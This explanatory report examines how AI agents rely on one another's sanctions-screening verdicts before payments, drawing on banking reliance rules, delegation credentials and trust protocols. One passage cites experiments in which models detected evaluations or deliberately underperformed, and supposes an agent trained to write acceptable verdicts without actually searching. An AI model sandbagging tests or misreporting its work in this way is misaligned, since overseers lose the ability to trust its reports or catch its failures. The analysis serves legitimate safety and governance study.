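| Control | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | The company | The shared framework defines the terms and enforces the format | The company internally; outsiders only if they adopt the same standard |
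| Provenance records | The company | Each organisation signs its own records; the framework supplies a shared log and identities | Only volunteers, with no widely trusted body to issue identities |
| Check against the original task | The company | Each organisation for its own results; joint tests require an agreement | The company, for its own results |

Between organisations, the agreement also has to state which sanctions list "compliant" refers to. Reid and colleagues note that a signed shared record shows that an organisation stands by its account, but doesn't prove that the action took place.

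A check can also go out of date before an agent acts on it. In one of their examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new one. A "compliant" verdict from Monday could go out of date in the same way if the authorities added the payee to the list on Tuesday. The screening agent's report should therefore be dated, and the payment agent should reject a verdict older than the current list. A waiting period before the payment becomes final would also help, since the company cannot take money back from another organisation on its own authority.

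### How strong the evidence is

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective ways to stop errors from spreading, citing Barrak's experiment. That is weak support, because most of the largest gain in the experiment probably did not come from the handoffs. They also cite Cemri and colleagues, who found that about a third of failures involved poor coordination between agents. This shows that the problem was common in the systems studied, but not that giving handoffs fixed fields would solve it.

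The best argument for structured handoffs is that they expose omissions, and this does not depend on either study. In the payment example, they would reveal that a screening agent had reported no search of the payee's owners, but not that an agent had searched only the wrong spelling and then filled in every field correctly, unless the company had also specified which spellings to search.

Reid and colleagues cite no study supporting provenance records on shared files. Their example is the AI Village's imaginary list of 93 contacts, where a tag could have shown that Sonnet had made the empty file itself. They concede that none of their proposed controls for that case is a clean fix. The agents might also have ignored a tag, since Opus 4.1 later ignored Heifer International's rejection recorded in its own memory.

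The check against the original task has no citation of its own either. The nearest evidence is again Barrak's experiment, in which the critics could see the original exam question and still missed most of the wrong answers that reached them. Critics would presumably do better if they could look up the answer, but might do worse if they ran on the screening agent's own model and used the same search tool.

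### Whether the handoff needs a rule of its own

On one reading, existing duties cover reliance between agents because those duties fall on the company that deploys the agents. A company that pays a sanctioned firm has broken the law whichever agent made the mistake. In the United States, the Treasury can impose a civil penalty even if the payer did not know whom it was paying. Singapore's principle that organisations answer for their agents supports this reading. Reid and colleagues add that an identifiable person should be answerable for each agent, as a manager is for staff. A company can choose that person in advance, so accountability does not depend on finding the one decisive error afterwards.

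General duties like these let the company look for the cheapest check that works. If a law required a second check on every verdict, the company could easily comply by adding a second agent that used the same model and the same list. In the illustrative figures, that second agent cost more than it saved.

There is a case for a separate requirement only when the company's own liability leads it to check too little. This can happen because the fine is smaller than the harm to other people, which a regulator can correct by raising the fine. It can also happen because false clearances tend to stay hidden. Suppose the authorities discover only one violation in ten. A violation that would cost the company $50,000 if discovered then has an expected cost of $5,000, and the value of the independent check falls from about $96 per payment to less than $10. A fine ten times as large would restore the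 incentive in theory, but some companies could not pay it.

When companies rely on each other's agents, the paying company may also be unable to find out what it needs to know. Its logs and monitoring cover only its own systems, and most developers in the index by Staufer and colleagues disclosed no internal safety results. Some harms may also arise from many individually reasonable actions, leaving an injured party no decisive contributor to pursue. Reid and colleagues identify these gaps but make no policy recommendations and leave the question of new law to lawyers and regulators.

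The first reading is more convincing inside one company, because the company controls both agents, can test them together and bears the losses from their mistakes. A special rule on handoffs would add little there, as long as somebody audits a random sample of cleared payments to find violations.

The argument for a separate requirement is better when one company relies on another's agent, but the paying company lacks information more than it lacks an order to check. Lawmakers could require anyone who sells compliance judgements to disclose error rates on difficult names, give notice when the model or its tools change, and state what each verdict covers. A large customer can already get all this by contract, so the rule would mainly help smaller ones. It would do little in an open environment, where the paying company may not know who runs the screening agent. There, it is safer never to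 release money on a stranger's verdict alone.

It is too early to write particular technical controls into law because there is little evidence for any of them. It is also too early to require Chen's proposed pre-deployment tests of how agents come to trust one another by law, because nobody has yet shown which test results would predict fewer unlawful payments.

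## What the literature on delegation settles and leaves open

Banks relied on other institutions' compliance checks long before companies had AI agents, and international standards set out when they may do so. The much newer research on delegation between AI agents explains in detail how to grant and limit an agent's authority and how to assign responsibility for the result. It offers less help with deciding whether another agent's verdict is correct.

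### How banks rely on one another's checks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards behind most countries' rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 17 lets countries allow a bank to rely on another firm's checks of a new customer. These checks establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the account for. The recommendation sets several conditions:

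- The bank immediately obtains the information that the checks produced.
- The bank makes sure that the other firm will supply copies of the documents on request and without delay.
- The bank makes sure that an authority supervises the other firm, and that the firm has proper measures for checking customers and keeping records.
- Countries consider the level of risk in the place where the other firm is based.
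- The bank remains responsible for the checks.

*Customer Due Diligence*, part of the UK's 2007 money laundering regulations (since replaced), also required the other firm to consent to being relied on.

These rules do not apply to the company in the payment example, which is not a bank, but it can still check whether its agents would meet them. The conditions on information would be easy to meet, because the screening agent could send the names it searched, the owners it found and the closest entries on the sanctions list within seconds, and the company could store copies. A payment agent that receives only the word "compliant" has less information than a bank would need before opening an account.

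Supervision is harder to reproduce for AI agents. It gives a bank independent evidence about the firm it relies on. Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), guidance for banks, describes reliance on firms that are themselves supervised or monitored. If a bank sells the screening agent, a supervisor may inspect the bank without ever testing the agent's latest version. The company using the agent would then have to test that version itself.

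A consent rule would prevent the less obvious mistake of using a verdict for a purpose it wasn't offered for. For example, the screening agent might run a quick search before a $200 refund, and the payment agent might later find the verdict in a shared file and use it to release $2 million. If each verdict stated which payment it covered, the payment agent could reject a verdict issued for a different one.

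Recommendation 17 does not cover outsourcing, in which another firm carries out the bank's own procedures under the bank's control. A company that configures its own screening agent is closer to outsourcing, so it should treat the agent's search as its own work. The recommendation also does not let a bank rely on others for the ongoing scrutiny of a customer's transactions, but the payment agent relies on another agent's report for every payment.

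### When the delegate has its own interests

Economists analyse delegation with the principal-agent model. A principal gives a job to a delegate (the economists' "agent") whose interests differ from its own and who knows things the principal does not. The principal cannot tell in advance whether the delegate is careful, or afterwards whether a good result came from care or luck. It can screen delegates, monitor their work, or reward and punish them for what it observes.

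Suppose a human reviewer at an outside firm saves $6 worth of time by skipping a thorough search. The company audits a share *a* of the verdicts, and each audit shows whether the reviewer did the search. A reviewer who is caught pays a penalty *F*. A reviewer who cares only about money will do the search if

a × F > $6

The penalty has to exceed $120 if the company audits one verdict in twenty, and $600 if it audits one in a hundred. If the delegate has nothing to lose, *F* is zero, so even auditing every verdict would give it no reason to search.

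A screening agent has nothing to lose, but it also gains nothing by skipping the search, because it wouldn't keep the $6. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly chosen objective can still make an agent act against its user's wishes. For example, if a developer rewarded the screening agent in training whenever users accepted its verdicts, the agent may have learned to write acceptable verdicts whether or not it had searched. The reward works somewhat like a wage, except that the developer gave it before the job began and the company was never shown what it rewarded.

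Audits of such an agent are still useful because the company can change or replace it. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed on a test. The company's audits should therefore look like ordinary orders.

The principal-agent model applies more fully to a vendor. Suppose a thorough search costs the vendor 40 cents more in computing than a quick one. If the company audits one verdict in a hundred and can always recognise a quick search, a contractual penalty of more than $40 for each one it catches would make thorough searches cheaper for the vendor. The penalty would not help if the vendor searched thoroughly with a poor tool. The company would have to plant sanctioned names among its orders to find that fault.

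### Who answers for a wrong verdict

FATF leaves responsibility with the bank that relies on the checks. Mark Burgess reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, using promise theory to trace who caused an outcome. His "downstream principle" holds the receiver of a result responsible for what it accepts. The principle follows from the premise that no agent can make a promise on another's behalf, so a sender can offer a result, but the receiver decides whether to accept it. If a tool returns false results, the agent that called the tool is responsible for rejecting them, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

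The principle is good practical advice, because a receiver can protect itself by getting the same service from several providers. But a receiver can only reject what it has reason to doubt, and a payment agent that sees one word has no reason to doubt it. If a programmer has also fixed the agent's rule for releasing payments, the agent makes no choice of its own. On Burgess's account, its user then fully determines its behaviour, so the responsibility would fall on the company. Burgess describes causes and leaves each society to decide how to do justice.

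Tomašev and colleagues trace liability through contracts instead. Suppose agent A gives B a task, and B gives part of it to C. B checks C's work, combines it with its own and sends A the result, along with signed statements from each stage. A checks B's own work and then checks whether B verified C's. If a mistake by C costs A money, A claims from B, and B can claim from C. Tasks pass from A to B to C and outputs return the same way, so the agent that delegates a task is also the downstream agent that receives the output. Burgess and Tomašev and colleagues therefore agree that this agent should check the output.

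In a long delegation chain, the user may be unable to find out who was responsible for a failure. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI agent without assets cannot pay a claim, so only its operator could usefully accept liability. If one company runs every agent, one agent's promise to compensate another brings the company no money, so its protection comes from the requirement to stop.

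### A chain of narrower permissions

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give an agent a task so that others can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. The person issues a credential, a signed digital document that identifies the agent and its user and sets out the agent's permissions and their limits.

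The design builds on earlier proposals to give each running instance of an agent its own identifier. Alan Chan, one of its authors, helped develop that idea. Chan and others also proposed a broader "agent infrastructure", which would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

In the payment example, a delegation chain could work as follows:

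1. The finance manager, who is the user, signs a credential for an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and assigns it to others. The orchestrator may have approved invoices paid until Friday, up to a total of $200,000.
2. The orchestrator issues a narrower credential to the screening agent, which may read the sanctions list and the ownership records for these payees. It has no access to the bank account.
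3. The screening agent signs a verdict of "compliant" for order 4417, an invoice for $48,000.
4. The orchestrator permits the payment agent to send $48,000 to the account on that invoice within the next hour, provided that a signed "compliant" for order 4417 is attached.
5. The payment agent checks the signatures and limits and releases the money.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital tokens for this purpose. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, such as limiting access to one folder or to reading only. An attacker who takes over the screening agent still cannot send a payment directly, and one who takes over the payment agent can send at most $48,000, and only within the hour.

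Common login standards were not designed for such chains. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, which lets an app access a user's account without the password, assumes a person is present to consent and that access passes directly from one app to one service. Companies that use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to let an agent reuse the user's token or give the agent a broad permanent key. Either practice makes it much harder for the company to tell who did what. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a related login standard, would record each step from the original user through the intermediate agents.

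### What a signed credential proves

The screening agent's software digitally signs the verdict with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes "blocked" to "compliant", the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows whose key signed the verdict and that nobody has altered it since. Together with the credential, it shows that the company authorised the screening agent to judge order 4417. It does not show that the agent read the sanctions list, or read it correctly.

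The company could ask for stronger evidence, such as a signed receipt for each search from the server that holds the list. It could also run the search as an ordinary program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the computation was correct without revealing the data.

| Evidence with the verdict | What it establishes | How "compliant" could still be wrong |
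|---|---|---|
| Signature and credential | An authorised agent sent this exact verdict | The agent never opened the list |
| Signed search receipt | The server answered this query from this version of the list | The query used the wrong spelling, or the agent misread the answer |
| Proof of a correct search | The search program ran correctly on this name | The program does not try other spellings |
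| Separate search of other spellings | Those spellings do not match either | A sanctioned person owns the firm |

Agent protocols sometimes require proof of identity for risky work. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an IETF draft and not a standard, would make an agent eligible for financial transactions and delegation chains once it passed one of three tests. Its operator could prove control of a web domain, register the agent in a public log, or combine the domain test with a signature from a blockchain address. A careless screening agent on a genuine company website could pass. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) likewise notes that web certificates authenticate domains, not conduct.

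South and colleagues show that a credential can record an agent's limitations as well as its identity. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent to diagnose a patient through a medical portal. The agent cannot process a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credential had recorded that the agent reads only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Similarly, the screening agent's credential could record that the agent does not check ownership, and the payment agent could then hold any payment that requires an ownership check. This works only for limitations that somebody knows about and records.

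### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that contained the billing records. Users could name the file where it saved their debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records, although the user had no permission to change them.

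Suppose the company also has an email agent that answers suppliers' questions but cannot make payments. A supplier writes that the money for order 4417 never arrived. The email agent asks the payment agent to send it again, and the payment agent, which has standing permission to pay approved suppliers, pays a second time. Both agents are genuine and neither has broken into anything.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions that expire when a task ends, with human approval where the stakes are high. The company could also limit the payment agent to the permissions that arrive with each request. The email agent has no permission to order a second payment, so its message would have no effect.

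This remedy does not stop a false verdict. The screening agent can't send money either, but its "compliant" verdict activates the payment agent's permission. The company designed the chain this way, and screening would have no purpose if the verdict didn't affect payment. Reducing the screening agent's access to the bank account does not limit that effect.

### Six bases for trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might accept another's work. It examines A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate tasks; AP2, a protocol from Google, PayPal and others that lets agents pay on a user's behalf; and Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposal for public registries of agents on a blockchain. The table applies the six grounds to the payment example.

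| Basis | In the payment example | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A certifier vouches for the screening agent | Issuing and revoking certificates | The certificate outlasts the version that the certifier examined |
| Claim | The agent's own card lists "sanctions screening" | Almost nothing | The card overstates what the agent can do |
| Proof | Evidence shows that a specified search ran | Computing, delay and sometimes special hardware | The specification leaves out other spellings |
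| Stake | The vendor deposits money that it loses after a false clearance | Money tied up, and someone to judge disputes | Nobody discovers the false clearance |
| Reputation | Other customers rate the agent | Time to build a record | Customers collude or never learn that a verdict was wrong |
| Constraint | Software limits what each agent can do | Engineering work and lost flexibility | The harmful action is within the limits |

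Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. For high-impact actions, they recommend relying mainly on proof and stake, together with strict constraints. Reputation may help an agent choose among eligible partners but should not replace proof. Their study compares designs without testing them experimentally, so it does not show how many bad payments each basis would prevent.

They may also underrate certificates for a case like this one. They object that certificates are often too coarse and go out of date as an agent's behaviour changes. But a certificate could name the exact version tested and its error rate on transliterated names. The payment agent would learn more from that than from a proof that the screening agent had correctly searched the wrong spelling.

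The deposit needed to deter false clearances depends heavily on how often they are detected. If a sanctioned firm offers the vendor $20,000 for a false clearance, and the authorities discover one such clearance in ten, the vendor's deposit would have to exceed $200,000 to make the bribe unprofitable. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues describe, work counts as successful unless the delegating agent challenges it within a set period. If somebody finds the error later, the delegate's reputation suffers but its deposit is safe. A false "compliant" would usually go unchallenged during that period, because nobody complains about one.

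Hu and Rong expect repeated penalties to push agents towards safer behaviour, but an agent without lasting memory would carry on as before unless somebody changed it.

Several agents can also judge a result together. Tomašev and colleagues describe a verification game that rewards the agents whose answer matches the majority. Suppose six agents check whether a firm is under sanctions. If five search for one spelling of its name and find nothing, while the sixth finds it under another spelling, the five share the reward and the sixth gets nothing. The game works better when the agents' errors are independent, but experiments on language models give little reason to assume they are.

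Trust can also pass through an intermediary. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* proposes a web of trust in which agents vouch for one another, and addresses whether one agent can trust another's judgement about other agents. The danger, as with EigenTrust's single score, is that an agent gains influence over the choice of other screening agents because it is good at screening payees.

Hu and Rong, like Ethereum's ERC-8004, would require stronger evidence for riskier tasks. ERC-8004 gives ordering a pizza as a low-risk example and making a medical diagnosis as a high-risk one. In Hu and Rong's scheme, a small, reversible payment needs signed instructions, narrow permissions and perhaps a small deposit. A large payment also needs proof and a deposit sized to the worst possible loss. This is sensible for ordinary payment errors, but a $500 payment to a sanctioned firm could fall into the lower tier and still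 lead to a large fine, because the penalty need not be proportional to the amount.

Current protocols provide few of these protections. AP2 gives the payment agent a signed mandate showing that the user authorised the purchase, but Hu and Rong point out that the mandate does not show that the reasoning behind the payment was correct. AP2 also has no way to hold money until evidence arrives or to take it back. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding a field to A2A where the delegating agent states in advance what evidence it will require. The payment company could ask for a search receipt and a list of the spellings tried, and an agent that could not supply them would decline the task. This is close to FATF's requirement that a bank obtain the underlying information.

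Most of these ideas have had little testing in practice. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of work on identity, reputation, stakes and automatic payment, finds mostly local protocols, architectural proposals and single prototypes.

### Permissions that can only narrow

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed way to constrain agents. The system applies a company's rules to each action an agent proposes, including each call to another agent. When one agent calls another, the system combines their permissions so that the second agent is always at least as restricted as the first.

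Suppose the orchestrator may read invoices, search the sanctions list and send payments, while the screening agent may read invoices, search the list and email suppliers. Several things happen when the orchestrator calls the screening agent:

- The screening agent gets only the tools that both agents may use, which are reading invoices and searching the list.
- If the orchestrator has $5 of computing budget left and the screening agent's usual limit is $8, the limit for this task is $5.
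- The stricter of the two agents' security settings applies.
- Any requirement for human approval carries over, and the record of what happened grows with each step.

These rules stop an agent from gaining access by passing its work to a less restricted one. But in the payment chain, if a called agent can use only tools that its caller may use, the orchestrator needs permission to send payments before the payment agent can send any on its behalf. The orchestrator may also read a lot of text from outside the company, which makes it a good target for an attacker. To avoid this, the finance manager could issue a permission that only the payment agent can use, and the orchestrator could pass it along without being able to spend money itself.

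Tripathi and colleagues report that their system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks and the records needed for an audit were 98.6% complete. A violation here means a breach of the company's rules, such as accessing data the agent isn't allowed to see. A screening agent that uses its permitted search tool, misses a name and reports "compliant" hasn't broken any of these rules.

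Tripathi and colleagues treat it as a failure if an agent spends its whole budget and leaves nothing usable, so the system steers the agent towards saving a draft, a record or a partial result as the money runs low. This helps an agent writing a report, but it might push a screening agent that can answer only "compliant" or "blocked" into a verdict before it has finished searching. The screening agent would need a third option, such as "search incomplete", that stops the payment.

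### Whether tight permissions make trust unnecessary

A security engineer might reply that the payment agent need not believe anything about the screening agent if its permissions are tight enough. Hu and Rong give some support to this view by calling constraint "a substitute for trust", because it limits what an agent can do whatever its intentions. An ordinary program can enforce the limits, so a persuasive message cannot override them. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) draws on similar concerns about leaving a language model in sole charge of security procedures.

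The reply is correct for many kinds of harm. Nobody has to trust the screening agent with the bank account if it can't access it. Permissions can also reduce the need for checks. In the illustrative figures, an independent check was worth about $96 per payment when a violation cost the company $50,000. If holding each payment for two days halved the expected loss from a false clearance, the check would be worth about $48, and a check priced at $60 would no longer be worth buying.

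But the payment agent must be able to pay someone, and the screening agent's verdict determines who. In the same figures, the screening agent cleared 20 violations out of 10,000 orders. The permissions would stop none of those payments if each went to an approved account, for the correct amount and within every limit.

The company could tighten the permissions further by allowing payments only to suppliers on an approved list. The payment agent would then not need the screening agent's verdict on each order, but it would rely, without checking, on the judgement of whoever approved the suppliers for the list. That person or agent could also have missed a spelling, and a sanctioned person could buy a supplier after its approval.

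Tomašev and colleagues suggest making less depend on such a judgement by delegating a task only if somebody can verify its result precisely, and otherwise splitting it into smaller tasks until that becomes possible. The company could split "Is this payee lawful?" into several questions. An ordinary program can confirm that the list is current, that the search covered every standard transliteration and that the ownership record is recent. But if the search finds a similar name, somebody still has to decide whether the two names belong to the same firm. No permission or signature can settle that, so the payment agent should hold the money until it has evidence from a source other than the screening agent or a person decides.
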